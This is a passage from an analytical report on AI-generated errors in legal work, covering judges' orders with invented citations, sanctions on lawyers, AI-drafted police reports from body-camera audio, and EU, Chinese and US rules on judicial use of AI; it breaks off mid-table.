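The appeal court also concluded that sending the case back to Wingate would damage public respect for the courts, and that this outweighed the work a new judge would have to repeat. The third judge, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which cancels the injunction and orders the reassignment. The sharpest criticism of Wingate, including the accusation that he manipulated the law to suit a policy agenda, therefore comes from two of the three judges.

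Neals also reached the same result twice, so he too may have just repeated his first decision. But he withdrew the whole opinion and took about a month to issue another, while Wingate replaced his order within a day of the state's complaint. Neals had time to reconsider the case from scratch, though the delay doesn't prove that he did.

The Georgia Supreme Court chose a milder remedy, changing who drafts the order but not who decides the case. This makes sense where the false material came from one side's lawyer, but it would not have helped in Mississippi, where the material came from the judge's chambers.

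### Signatures from lawyers who had not read the document

Lawyers who represent public bodies have made the same mistakes in their filings. In a dispute over legal fees in Aberdeen, Mississippi, lawyers for the city submitted two documents with citations that AI had invented, and lawyers for a man who claimed he was owed fees submitted one.

According to Blaze News' *Livid judge cancels trial and busts lawyers for faking briefs with AI* (2026), one lawyer on each side had used AI for research or drafting without checking the results, and the other had signed the document electronically without reading it. Because each filing carried two names, a clerk or opponent could easily assume that two lawyers had checked it.

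Judge Sharion Aycock called the case an example of the risk of acting as a "rubberstamp". She held responsible both the lawyers who had used AI and those who had only signed. This rule is sensible because lawyers could otherwise escape blame by not reading what they sign.

Georgia's high court justices disagreed about whether a district attorney's office should share responsibility for a prosecutor's use of AI citations. The prosecutor admitted that she had not verified them. The court had identified nine suspect cases, and she added another 12 to that list. The court reprimanded both her and the office. Two justices objected to reprimanding the office, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia High Court Admonishes D.A.’s Office, Over “Vehement” Dissent* (2026). They argued that a district attorney must be able to rely on her staff, and that this district attorney had apologised, disciplined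 the prosecutor and promised new policies.

The district attorney can't personally look up every citation in her office's briefs, so the dissenting justices have a point about her. But the majority reprimanded the office, which could have required a second person to check the citations. Looking up all 21 cases would have taken about an hour at three minutes each. Because of the false citations, Payne waited almost eight months between the first refusal and the supreme court's ruling, and she still has no valid answer to her request.

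The same reasoning applies to a judge's chambers. Wingate and Neals both described mistakes by junior staff, but a judge decides how much to delegate and who checks the work. A draft containing a clerk's error becomes an order only by the judge's authority.

### How common such cases are

In the second half of 2026, National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* reported more than 2,046 recorded cases worldwide in which litigants had filed false authorities, including 1,397 in the United States. Damien Charlotin's crowd-sourced AI Hallucination Cases Database collects such cases. The Volokh Conspiracy post about *Cousins*, the Mississippi order, credits Charlotin with the tip.

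Such a count includes only errors that somebody noticed and reported. More than two thirds of the recorded cases are American, perhaps partly because the public can easily read American court documents. An increase from year to year could mean that lawyers are making more errors or that more people are looking for them. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many filings involved AI.

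Even less is known about errors by courts themselves. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts does not systematically track incidents involving AI and the integrity of court filings. It described its knowledge as anecdotal in a letter to Grassley, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025).

In both federal cases, lawyers for the losing side exposed the errors. They had a strong reason to check the orders, and their clients could pay them to do it. A tenant who loses an eviction case without a lawyer has the same reason but may not know how to look up a precedent. If losing parties check the citations in only one case in ten, and errors are equally common in the rest, nine flawed orders go unnoticed for each one found.

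Researchers could get a better estimate by checking every citation in a random sample of orders. If none of 1,000 orders cited a nonexistent case, the true rate would probably be below 0.3%. They could also check orders from before 2022 to see how many bad references judges and clerks produced without LLMs.

In 2024, the Fifth Circuit published a notice that told lawyers to check their filings but cited the wrong rule, apparently because someone had left out a digit. The law firm King & Spalding repeated the mistake in its own analysis, and another judge also cited the wrong rule. The notice was still uncorrected on the court's website more than two years later. There is no evidence that AI caused the error, but it shows how easily a false reference can spread when it comes from a court.

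### Fines for lawyers, a new judge for the case

Lawyers and judges faced very different consequences. The table also includes *Fletcher v. Experian*, in which the Fifth Circuit fined a private lawyer in February 2026.

| Person | What went wrong | Formal consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer in *Fletcher* | Unverified AI material in a brief; lack of candour | $2,500 fine |
| Four lawyers in the Aberdeen case | Unverified AI material or unread filings | Reported fines of $1,000–3,500 and a two-year ban from the district |
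| Georgia prosecutor | False citations in briefs and a draft order | Six-month ban from the state supreme court |
| Georgia trial judge | Issued the prosecutor's draft | Instruction to issue a new order |
| Wingate | Invented material in two versions of an order | Loss of the case |
| Neals | False quotations and case outcomes in an opinion | None reported |

The Aberdeen figures come from a lawyer's post on X that Blaze News cites. Smith, who wrote the ruling on Wingate, was also one of the judges in *Fletcher*, according to *26-05* by 1910andbeyond.

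A senator investigated Wingate, and an appeal court publicly accused him of carelessness and worse, which many judges would probably find more painful than a $2,500 fine. Still, he kept his other cases and paid nothing.

Part of the reason is that a judge can order a lawyer to explain a false citation, but lawyers have no such power over judges. Christina Frohock, a law professor at the University of Miami, told Vance and Bose in July 2025 that the public would probably never learn what had happened unless an appeal court demanded an explanation. One eventually came in response to a senator's letter. AI use is also hard to prove. Mississippi Today's *Did federal judge use AI to write order?* reports that Ben Cooper, a law professor at the University of Mississippi, called it virtually impossible to know whether someone in the judge's office had used AI.

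There are also principled reasons for treating judges differently from lawyers, the most important being judicial independence. If other officials could punish a judge for a bad order, they could also punish one whose decisions they disliked. The Mississippi case involved a politically divisive law, and the inquiry came from a senator, so this danger is plausible. Judges also have no client and usually nothing to gain from a false citation, while a lawyer may win a case with one.

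Appeals can correct judges' mistakes, but they are slow and expensive, and many people can't afford them. An injunction that the appeals court found badly reasoned stopped Mississippi from enforcing its law for 14 months. A false order also does more direct harm than a false brief, because people have to obey it.

McDuff's argument that AI did not determine the result is also weak, because courts don't accept it from lawyers. The Georgia Supreme Court punished the prosecutor without deciding whether she was right to oppose a new trial. If a lawyer must answer for false citations even when her side deserves to win, a correct result should not excuse a judge either.

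Judicial independence protects a judge's decisions much more than his failure to check them. A disciplinary body could examine whether a judge had a working system of review without judging whether he ruled correctly. Some judges already face such scrutiny. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a misconduct investigation in Oklahoma, where a state judge admitted to an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and that his order cited two nonexistent cases.

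The difference between lawyers' and judges' duty to explain their errors is harder to defend than the difference in fines. The lawyer in *Fletcher* was fined partly because she was not candid with the court, while Wingate could refuse to explain his order for almost three months. A rule could require any judge who withdraws an order to state publicly what was wrong, how it happened and whether anyone used AI, and to keep the original on the docket. This would not threaten the judge's independence, because it would not affect the decision itself.

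## Police reports drafted from body-camera recordings

Lawyers caught the invented witnesses in Mississippi by comparing a judge's order with the case file. A police report is often the first document in a case file, so an error there has less to contradict it. American officers spend up to 40% of their time writing reports, according to *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025). In April 2024, Axon, the world's largest maker of police body cameras, launched Draft One, a program that writes the first draft for them. Axon says 600 American police departments use it and that it has contributed to 600,000 reports, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish news article *Yapay zeka ABD polisine bela oldu* (July 2026).

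### From sound to a signed report

Speech recognition software first transcribes the recording's audio. The officer enters the type of crime, its severity and whether there was an arrest. An LLM then writes a narrative covering the background, what the officer did, how the suspect reacted and the grounds for suspicion. Where details are missing, it leaves bracketed blanks. A sample traffic report in Axon's *Draft One vs Other Generative AI Solutions for Police Report Writing* (2024) has a blank for "any final instructions or safety advice given to the driver". The officer fills in the blanks, corrects the text, signs an acknowledgement and submits the report.

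Draft One does not analyse the video. It can't detect that a man clenched his fist or that a car smelled of alcohol unless somebody said so aloud. Police in Manchester, New Hampshire, therefore trained officers to describe their actions and observations while recording. This fills gaps, but the program repeats the officer's description without checking it. If an officer shouts "stop resisting" at a man who is lying still, the audio suggests resistance and doesn't show that he is still. Officers can now also add typed notes, and a rival program, Code Four, uses the video as well.

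The transcript can be wrong too. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) tested a different speech recognition program, Whisper, on body-camera footage. Whisper did well on routine traffic stops, but in chaotic scenes, where a report often matters most, it repeated phrases and missed important details.

An LLM can write a false report even from a perfect transcript. In Heber City, Utah, the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background of a recording, and as a result the draft said an officer had turned into a frog, as Sims reports in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated*. The officer noticed the error. Axon says it calibrated the model to prevent speculation and embellishment, according to Police Magazine, but this doesn't help when the false material is in the recording.

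Less comical errors are harder to spot. If an officer says "so you took the phone" and Martin Keller says "yeah" to show that he is listening, the draft may contain a confession. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes an Australian test on a past case. Draft One wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but on the recording she had said there were no threats. An officer caught this error too, but during a test meant to find errors.

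### How a false detail becomes testimony

Police reports influence whether a suspect stays in jail before trial, what plea bargain he gets and how his lawyer prepares the defence, as Ferguson (2025) explains in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*. Prosecutors use the reports to decide on charges, and officers use them to apply for warrants.

If the invented threats had stayed in the Australian report, a prosecutor might have cited them in asking a court to keep the suspect in custody. Months later, the officer would probably have reread the report before testifying, and might by then have falsely remembered hearing about threats. The testimony would have matched the report, but both would have come from the same misreading, just as the charge and the sentence were both based on the wrong price for the Keller phone.

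Many psychology experiments have shown that misleading information after an event can change what people remember. It is unclear how often AI drafts change police officers' memories, but the acknowledgement still relies on the officer's memory. In Gilbert, Arizona, for example, officers confirm that the report is "an accurate representation of my recollection". That confirmation offers little protection if the draft has already altered the recollection.

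An officer could reduce the risk of the AI draft contaminating their memory by dictating a short account before seeing it and then comparing the two. The recording can settle many disagreements about what people said. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) therefore seems too pessimistic in considering the problem unsolvable even in theory, but these checks take time, which the program is supposed to save.

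Checking the draft against memory alone is unlikely to work. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) discusses a transcription and drafting tool that police in Hertfordshire, England, tried and abandoned. It points out that officers won't remember a whole conversation well enough to correct the transcript, and that comparing it with the audio takes a lot of time, with each minute of talk producing about a page.

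### Safeguards against signing without reading

Draft One has several features meant to keep officers attentive.

| Safeguard | What it can achieve | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks | Prompts the officer for missing details | Part of every draft |
| Planted errors | Show whether the officer read certain sentences | Warren, Michigan, uses them |
| Minimum share of text from the officer | Forces some writing | 10% in Warren |
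| Signed acknowledgement | Makes the officer answer for the text | Gilbert requires one |
| Limits on types of crime | Keep the tool away from serious cases | Non-violent offences only in Kent County, Michigan; no limit in Warren |

According to Axon, officers have to fill in the blanks before they can copy or submit the text. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that officers can also quickly delete the blanks. Blanks can reduce omissions, but only where the program detects that something is missing. They don't help officers catch a false sentence that seems complete.

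The planted errors are optional. In a demonstration that WXYZ describes in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*, the program inserted a sentence about a suspect with "a convincing alibi involving a time loop". An officer who skims the draft will notice this, but may still miss that the draft has changed a woman's "no threats" to "threats". Catching every planted error of this kind would therefore be little evidence that officers catch real errors. Officers may also learn to search for the absurd sentences and stop checking once they have removed them.

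More realistic planted errors would be a better test, but as with draft judgments, the software would have to keep the errors out of the final document, and such controls can fail. Axon told the police in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that had let officers bypass its safeguards at least three times.

The 10% minimum is also weak. In a 500-word report, an officer could meet it by typing 50 words without checking the other 450. By default, Draft One covers only minor incidents and charges, but departments can change this, and Warren and Dearborn Heights in Michigan let officers use AI for reports on any crime.

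None of the published studies measures whether any of these features helps officers catch more errors. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, told a 2026 conference that officers may check the first few drafts carefully and then relax after dozens of seemingly accurate ones, according to Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*. He presented this common concern about automation bias as a risk rather than a finding.

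### Time saved in Manchester and elsewhere

Axon advertised that Draft One had cut report-writing time by 82%. The figure came from officers' own estimates in Fort Collins, Colorado, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*. In *No Man's Hand* (2024), Adams, Barter and colleagues tested the tool in a randomised trial in Manchester, giving it to 42 officers while 43 others wrote reports as usual. Records showed when each officer opened and submitted a report.

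The researchers analysed 755 reports in several ways. The ranges below are calculated from their standard errors.

| Reports included | Change with Draft One | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All 755, in minutes | −30 | −107 to +48 |
| All 755, in per cent | −2% | −20% to +20% |
| Without the longest 5%, in minutes | +3 | −4 to +10 |
| Under four hours, in minutes | +2 | −6 to +10 |
| Under one hour, in minutes | +0.4 | −3 to +4 |

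The first row, the researchers' planned main analysis, is almost useless because it could have reliably detected only a change of nearly two hours or more, about the average duration of a report in the control group. The researchers describe the study as well powered, but the durations varied about eleven times as much as they had assumed when calculating how many reports they needed, because some reports stayed open for a very long time.

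The other rows are much more informative, and rule out both an 82% saving and Axon's later suggestion that officers could cut their time in half. But they don't support the researchers' conclusion that departments should expect no saving, because a saving of 10%, for example, would still fit the percentage analysis.

Adams and colleagues suggest that writing the narrative is only part of the work of completing a report. Officers also have to enter data about every person and piece of evidence, and many already use templates for common offences. Editing the AI draft takes time too. According to Techdirt, Matthew Barter, the Manchester lieutenant who took part in the research, said it was "just easier to type the report themselves".

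Averages may hide differences between officers. Warren's police commissioner said that skilled writers gained little from Draft One, while weaker ones gained a lot. That would be a benefit, but weaker writers may also be worse at noticing misleading sentences in a draft.

The 2024 trial tested an early version in one city, but later experience elsewhere has also been disappointing. EFF reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after three months because reviewing the drafts used up much of the time saved. The ACLU article quotes a 2025 evaluation by Walley and Glasspoole-Bird in which a different tool added 18.5 minutes per incident. This appears to be the evaluation of the Hertfordshire pilot that the Open University lists.

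Based on customer surveys, Axon still claims savings of about 300,000 hours over 600,000 reports, or half an hour per report. In the Manchester trial, officers without AI averaged 47 minutes for the entire report, including data entry, with the longest 5% excluded.

### What experienced supervisors noticed

In a 2026 experiment, Adams et al. asked 92 police supervisors to rate finished reports without telling them which involved AI. The supervisors had approved reports for an average of 22 years. They gave 354 ratings across 80 reports, 20 of which officers had written with Draft One.

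The AI-assisted reports received significantly lower ratings for accuracy. Adams estimates that using AI moved a report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. The reports came from a randomised trial, and officers had already reviewed the drafts, so the ratings reflect errors that remained after human review.

The evidence is only suggestive. There was no reliable difference in overall quality, and accuracy was one of several measures. If AI had no effect on six independent measures, there would still be about a 26% chance that at least one crossed the usual threshold for significance. All six estimates were negative, but ratings of the same report tend to be correlated, so this is weaker confirmation than six independent results would be. The supervisors also rated how accurate a report seemed to them rather than counting its errors against the recording.

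The same experiment casts doubt on supervisors as a second check. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete but approved them at the same rate as the other reports, only about 22%. However, the experiment included only 20 AI-assisted reports, so it could have missed a difference of ten percentage points in approval. The supervisors did no better than chance at guessing which reports involved AI.

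### The missing first draft

In 2025, EFF used public records to investigate how police departments could check their officers' use of Axon's Draft One. It found that the program did not keep the first draft, which disappeared once the officer had pasted the text into the report and closed the window. An Axon product manager said this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers.

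The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what the officer had changed. Some departments could not list which reports had been drafted with AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that theirs were not searchable. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, requires a disclosure in each one, so it could search for the words "Draft One" and found over 3,000 reports from four months.

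In a statement to Ars Technica for *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon replied that it designed the program to mirror existing practice, in which police keep only the final, approved report. Officers aren't expected to save every sentence they delete while typing. They remain fully responsible for the report's content, which is a reasonable answer to the question of who is accountable.

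When an officer writes a report without AI, any sentences she deletes are her own. A report that begins as an AI draft has two sources, and it can matter a great deal which one introduced an error. Suppose the final report says that a suspect made threats, but the recording contains none. If the threats were in the first draft, the officer overlooked the AI's mistake. If they weren't, she added them herself, perhaps deliberately. The recording proves the statement false in both cases, but only the first draft can help distinguish carelessness from a possible lie. Generating a new draft from the same audio would not reliably show what the first one said, because an LLM can produce different text each time.

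Deleting first drafts also makes it impossible to measure the catch rate in ordinary police work. An auditor who had the recording, first draft and final report for a sample of cases could count the errors in the drafts and see how many the officers removed. Without the drafts, the auditor can count only the errors that remain. Ten errors in 100 final reports could come from an accurate program and careless officers, or from a poor program and very attentive ones.

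### Two state laws

The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect in May 2025 and requires each agency to have a policy on generative AI. Its sponsor, Stephanie Pitcher, a former prosecutor, knew of several agencies using Draft One, according to Route Fifty's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more* (2025). A report written with AI must contain a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they read and reviewed it for accuracy. The law does not require agencies to keep the first draft, so readers can tell that AI was used but not what it wrote.

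California went further with SB 524, which became law in October 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 524* requires agencies to name the AI program in the report and have the officer sign a statement that the facts are true and correct. Agencies must keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it processed. While the bill was pending, EFF wrote that Draft One, as then designed, could not comply.

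The law also provides that a draft is not the officer's statement. This is sensible because a defence lawyer could otherwise present a machine's error as the officer's own earlier account and her correction as a contradiction.

The law has gaps, though. It requires agencies to keep only the first draft, so if an officer generates a second one and edits that, comparing the first draft with the final report won't separate the software's changes from the officer's. The definition of AI covers programs that work from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so typing notes into a general chatbot may fall outside it. The section also does not specify when the defence may see the draft.

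Pitcher proposed a second Utah law, the *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026). It would have required police to publish which safeguards their software offered, including planted errors, and whether officers had to use them or could turn them off. According to FastDemocracy, the Senate passed the bill 28–0, but the House returned it and it was filed in March without becoming law. Outsiders in Utah therefore still have no easy way to find out which safeguards a department has switched on.

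### Prosecutors who refuse, and a court that doubts

The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, does not accept police narratives written with AI. In a memo quoted by EFF, the office says it has "legitimate concerns" about some current products. It reportedly objected that such software had confused witnesses' names and added officers who were not at the scene.

By April 2026, Connecticut's prosecutors had imposed a statewide moratorium on police use of AI report-writing tools, with the support of the police chiefs' association and the State Police. They want time to test the software, identify its flaws and set rules, according to *Conn. Officials Freeze Police Use of AI Report-Writing Tools*. The announcement of the moratorium also said the technology would make police departments more efficient.

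Prosecutors in Michigan disagree about AI-assisted reports. Kym Worthy, the prosecutor for Wayne County, which includes Detroit, warned that errors could jeopardise her cases and began writing a countywide policy. Macomb County's office asks departments to consult it first and recommends safeguards that include planting errors in drafts. In Kent County, the undersheriff said prosecutors liked the reports because they were more thorough. The supervisors in the 2026 experiment rated such reports as less complete, though the reports may be longer and more detailed.

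Refusing AI-assisted reports is the safest policy for a prosecutor who can't tell how accurate they are, but it relies on officers to be honest about using AI. The ban in Judge Neals's chambers relied on honesty too, and an intern ignored it. If supervisors with two decades of experience can't tell when a report was written with AI, prosecutors probably can't either.

Disclosing AI use may not give a court enough information to assess a police report. In November 2026, Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Maricopa County, Arizona, released a suspected drunk driver because he could not find probable cause, according to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*. The trooper's report included a disclosure that a program called Truleo had helped write it and that all facts came from the officer's own account. That account was not attached, so Fenzel could not tell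 what the AI had contributed.

The second case came from Gilbert, where the officer had used Draft One. Fenzel found probable cause for the minor charges but gave the report limited weight because it did not explain how much the AI had written. He rejected the felony charge because the report contained too little evidence of an imminent threat. Gilbert police said they knew of no other commissioner in the county who had raised such concerns about AI.

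Both officers had disclosed that they used AI, so the court had reason to doubt the reports, but it could not tell what the software had added without the first draft or the trooper's original account. When no such record is available, officers have an incentive to disclose as little as possible.

Two days before the Gilbert arrest, the county's prosecutors had sent police agencies a draft of a longer disclosure, while admitting that they did not know exactly what judges wanted. An officer who signs it declares that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, and that the officer provided all the facts. This declaration may suit a program that tidies up an officer's own text, but an officer who used Draft One could not truthfully sign it, because Draft One takes many of the facts directly from the recording.

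## Rules on who answers for an AI-drafted document

Prosecutors in Maricopa County had to guess what a court would want to know about an AI-assisted police report. Judges who use AI themselves have more guidance. The European Union, China and the United States all leave the decision to a human judge, but they place very different duties on the courts and companies that supply the software. A tool that drafts the reasoning of a judgment and one that proofreads a judge's finished judgment show how these duties differ.

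### The European Union's line between drafting and proofreading

The EU's AI Act regulates software by its intended purpose and puts heavy duties on the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. Point 8(a) of the annex, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers systems meant to help judges research and interpret the facts and the law, and apply the law to a specific case. The legislators' reasons, set out in *Recital 61* (also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya), include possible bias, errors and opacity.

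The drafting tool clearly falls within point 8(a). The draft examples in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* include a program that analyses the facts, finds the law and generates the reasoning. They also include a program that uses templates to decide small claims, because its output is so close to the decision.

The maker of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, test its accuracy and build in automatic logging. The court that uses it must put competent people in charge of oversight and keep the logs for at least six months. Article 14(4)(b) names automation bias and requires the maker to supply the system in a way that enables its overseers to remain aware that they may rely on it too much. A maker could perhaps meet this modest requirement with training material and an on-screen warning, and the provision does not require anyone to measure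 how many errors judges catch.

These duties will apply from 2 December 2027, after an amendment in 2026 postponed them, as Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, explains.

The proofreading tool may be exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome. The system must also meet one of several conditions, such as improving the result of a completed human activity. The exemption makes sense for a spelling checker, because the judge has already reached her decision and knows what she meant to write. The European Commission considers software exempt if it only improves a judgment's language, and doubts that point 8(a) covers such software at all.

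The draft examples also exempt a tool that compares the judge's draft with the case file and points out facts the draft does not address. The tool must not assess credibility or suggest how to answer a factual question. In the Keller case, it could point out that the judge's draft doesn't mention the returned phone. If it displayed the phone's value as 480 euros rather than 650, it would be suggesting an answer and might lose the exemption. A developer could avoid this by making the alert read "the police form contains two prices", which is also better because it directs the judge to the form.

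The line is doubtful in at least three other situations:

- **Errors of law.** The Commission has no example of a tool that warns a judge that she applied the wrong article. Such a tool does improve finished human work. But to find the error it has to apply the law to the facts, which is exactly what point 8(a) describes, and its warning may change the sentence. It should probably count as high-risk.
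- **Machine-written drafts.** The exemption for proofreading assumes that a judge wrote the text. In Shenzhen, the software proofreads its own draft before the judge reviews it, so there is no completed human activity to improve.
- **Sentence comparisons.** A system that profiles people can never use the exemption, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. A proofreader that compares a sentence with those of similar offenders may do this if it evaluates the defendant's behaviour or personal history.

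A company can't avoid the duties by describing a drafting system as a set of harmless modules, because the European Commission wants to assess their combined effect. But software that only transcribes hearings or arranges events from the evidence in a timeline falls outside point 8(a). The Commission accepts that transcript errors may affect fundamental rights, but considers this irrelevant to the classification. The Act therefore regulates software according to how close it is to the decision. The wrong price in the Keller case came from an early step that might have carried none of these duties if the court had bought it as a separate product.

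All these examples could still change. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the software company Secure Privacy. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that even the final guidelines will not be binding, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Until a dispute arises, the maker of a proofreading tool judges for itself whether its product is exempt.

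### China's assisting software and responsible judge

China has no law specifically on AI in criminal proceedings, so the main guidance for its courts is the Supreme People's Court's Opinions of December 2022. Under the Opinions, AI may assist judges, but judges make the decisions and are responsible for them. A judge who accepts an AI-drafted paragraph or an AI proofreader's correction is therefore responsible for the result.

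Caixin reports that the court's president, Zhang Jun, restated this principle to China's legislature on 9 March 2026 and added that such systems should be developed steadily and prudently.

But the Opinions also set a timetable for adopting AI. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, all courts were to use it by the end of 2025, and by 2030 it should provide high-level support throughout the judicial process. Judges are formally allowed to decline the software's help, but in practice a judge with 744 cases a year has little choice if her colleagues use it and the court sets her caseload accordingly.

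Some Chinese courts have stricter rules for lawyers. The Blavatnik School reports that in 2025 the Maritime Court of Xiamen required lawyers in civil proceedings to fully disclose their use of AI. This disclosure helps judges know when to be suspicious of a lawyer's brief, but the ruling gives lawyers no similar warning about judgments.

### What American federal judges know about AI in their chambers

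The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts sent interim guidance to the federal courts in July 2025 and summarised it in a letter to Senator Grassley that October. The guidance allows courts to experiment with AI but warns against delegating decisions to it. Users should verify everything the software generates, and they remain accountable for their work. They should consider whether to disclose their use of AI, but they don't have to disclose it. The summary doesn't distinguish between drafting and proofreading. Individual courts can set their own policies.

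For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, most of them at Northwestern University, surveyed federal judges by email in December 2025. They contacted a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 US federal judges and received 112 responses (22.3%). Over 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was by far the most common use.

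Two of the 110 judges who answered the question about tasks (1.8%) said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and three said they used it to edit such documents. With so few positive answers, the true share of judges who draft with AI could be as high as about 6%, or over 100 judges, even if the respondents were typical. They may not have been, because judges uneasy about their use of AI had a reason to ignore the email.

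The answers were also inconsistent. Fifteen judges said they did not use AI in their work, although they had earlier reported using specific AI tools, three of them weekly. These fifteen made up over a quarter of all the judges who said they did not use it. Some may have forgotten occasional use. A disclosure rule would have the same problem, because judges can only disclose AI use that they remember and recognise.

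Judges would also have to know what their staff do. Some told Jaitley and colleagues that they did not know whether their staff used AI. One described a law clerk who, out of curiosity, had AI write a memo on a question she had already researched. Ten of the eleven cases the memo cited were fake. About a quarter of the judges had no official policy on AI in chambers, and 61% either had not been offered training by the court administration or were not sure whether they had. Only one in six district judges, the group that includes Wingate and Neals, had attended any.

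### California's rules and the Los Angeles pilot

California has two sets of provisions, both in the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025). Rule 10.430, which is binding, requires any court that allows generative AI to have a policy covering all use by its staff, and use by judges outside their work of deciding cases. Staff must take reasonable steps to verify the output. The documents judges produce when deciding cases are more important, but only the weaker standard 10.80 covers them. Under it, judges "should" verify AI material, including anything that others prepared for them, and "should consider" disclosing it.

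The binding rule requires disclosure of AI use only if a public document consists "entirely" of AI output. An earlier proposal from the Judicial Council of California would have required disclosure when AI wrote a substantial portion. Under the adopted version, a research attorney who changes one sentence of a ten-page AI draft does not have to disclose that AI wrote the rest.

In February 2026 the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, gave six civil judges access to Learned Hand, a program that summarises motions, does legal research and drafts tentative rulings. A tentative ruling is a provisional decision that the parties can see and argue against before it becomes final. The program can imitate a judge's style from samples of her writing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*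 (2026). Judges in the pilot must "review and edit" a draft before they adopt it.

That requirement is meant to protect the parties, but it also ensures that the ruling never consists entirely of AI output, so a court that follows it has no duty to disclose. Disclosure would be useful in a tentative ruling, because the losing side still has time to point out a mistake.

It is unclear whether the software has affected real cases. The court's executive officer said that judges and their research attorneys use it for tasks including drafting tentative rulings, but a spokesperson told CalMatters, a news organisation, that the court tests the software on motions it has already decided. LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, which republishes the investigation, notes that the contract, worth about $314,000, allows tests on live cases and that the court refused to say whether the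 parties know.

The contract also permits later use in criminal cases, for motions to exclude evidence and for petitions from people already convicted. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, objects to this. He also told the Los Angeles Times that a tentative ruling influences a judge who has not yet taken a position, even when a human clerk wrote it. A duty to edit the draft does little to prevent this anchoring. Shenzhen's guidelines are stricter on this point, because they require the judge to choose the outcome before the software writes the reasons.

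Learned Hand also checks its own drafts. Its founder, Shlomo Klapper, says its Deep Verify function checks every sentence against the cited sources, which judges can open through links. Under the European Commission's approach, this checker would probably count as part of the high-risk drafting system. California's standard 10.80 applies to any software that generates new content, so it covers an LLM that rewrites a sentence but not a spelling checker that only compares words with a dictionary.

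| Rules | Drafting tool | Proofreading tool |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk, with duties for the maker and the court | Exempt for language, doubtful for errors of law |
| China's 2022 Opinions | The judge decides and is responsible | Same principle |
| US federal interim guidance | The user verifies and is accountable | Same principle |
| California's standard 10.80 | The judge should verify and consider disclosure | Same, if the tool generates text |

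### The case for and against blaming the signer

Under all four sets of rules, the judge is responsible for the judgment, however much of it the software wrote. One objection is that a judge could be blamed for an error they had no real chance of finding.

Judges in the Los Angeles pilot did not choose the software. Judge Samantha Jessner, who chairs the court's technology committee, told CalMatters that until recently she had not known it might be used outside civil cases, because judges do not see contract negotiations. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but by May 2026 it had not published any results. A judge who signs a draft therefore answers for a tool whose error rate she can't look up and whose contract she hasn't seen. If she also has too many cases, she may not have time to check everything herself.

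However, dividing responsibility can leave nobody answerable. Suppose Martin Keller asks who is to blame for the 650 euros. The maker of the recognition program says it warned that scans may contain errors. The company that supplied the drafting model says the model received the wrong price. The court says its policy requires judges to review every draft, and the judge says she had four minutes. All of these excuses may be true, but Keller still has a conviction for the wrong offence. A signature at least identifies one person who must answer for the document.

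This argument strongly supports keeping the signer responsible, but only weakly supports holding her alone responsible. A court can be responsible for her workload without making her any less responsible for her reasons. Georgia's supreme court, for example, reprimanded both a prosecutor and her office for the same false citations.

A defendant should also be able to get a false fact removed without proving that the judge was careless. California asks judges to take "reasonable steps" to verify AI material. If a judge has little time and the software is usually right, checking the main citations may be reasonable even though she misses the wrong price. She would then have done nothing wrong, but the conviction would still need correcting.

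The signer is also badly placed to prevent the next error. The Los Angeles court has nearly 600 judicial officers and receives about 1.2 million cases a year, according to a press release from Learned Hand. If the court used the software in a tenth of these cases, and the software misread a struck-out number in one case out of 200, there would be 600 errors a year, or about one per judicial officer. Each officer would correct or miss a single mistake, and only the court or the company could recognise the pattern and fix the program.

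A sensible division of responsibility would require the judge to explain and correct her judgment, the court to provide enough time and training, and the company to report and repair recurring faults. The EU's rules for high-risk AI come closest to this, although they don't regulate caseloads.

### What an appellant could prove

A person appealing a judgment often doesn't need a record of the software. If the judgment values the phone at 650 euros, Martin Keller can prove the error with the police form. The case is harder if the judgment omits that he returned the phone, because the judge may have considered this unimportant, or the draft may have left it out without her noticing.

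| Measure | What it could help him prove | What would remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
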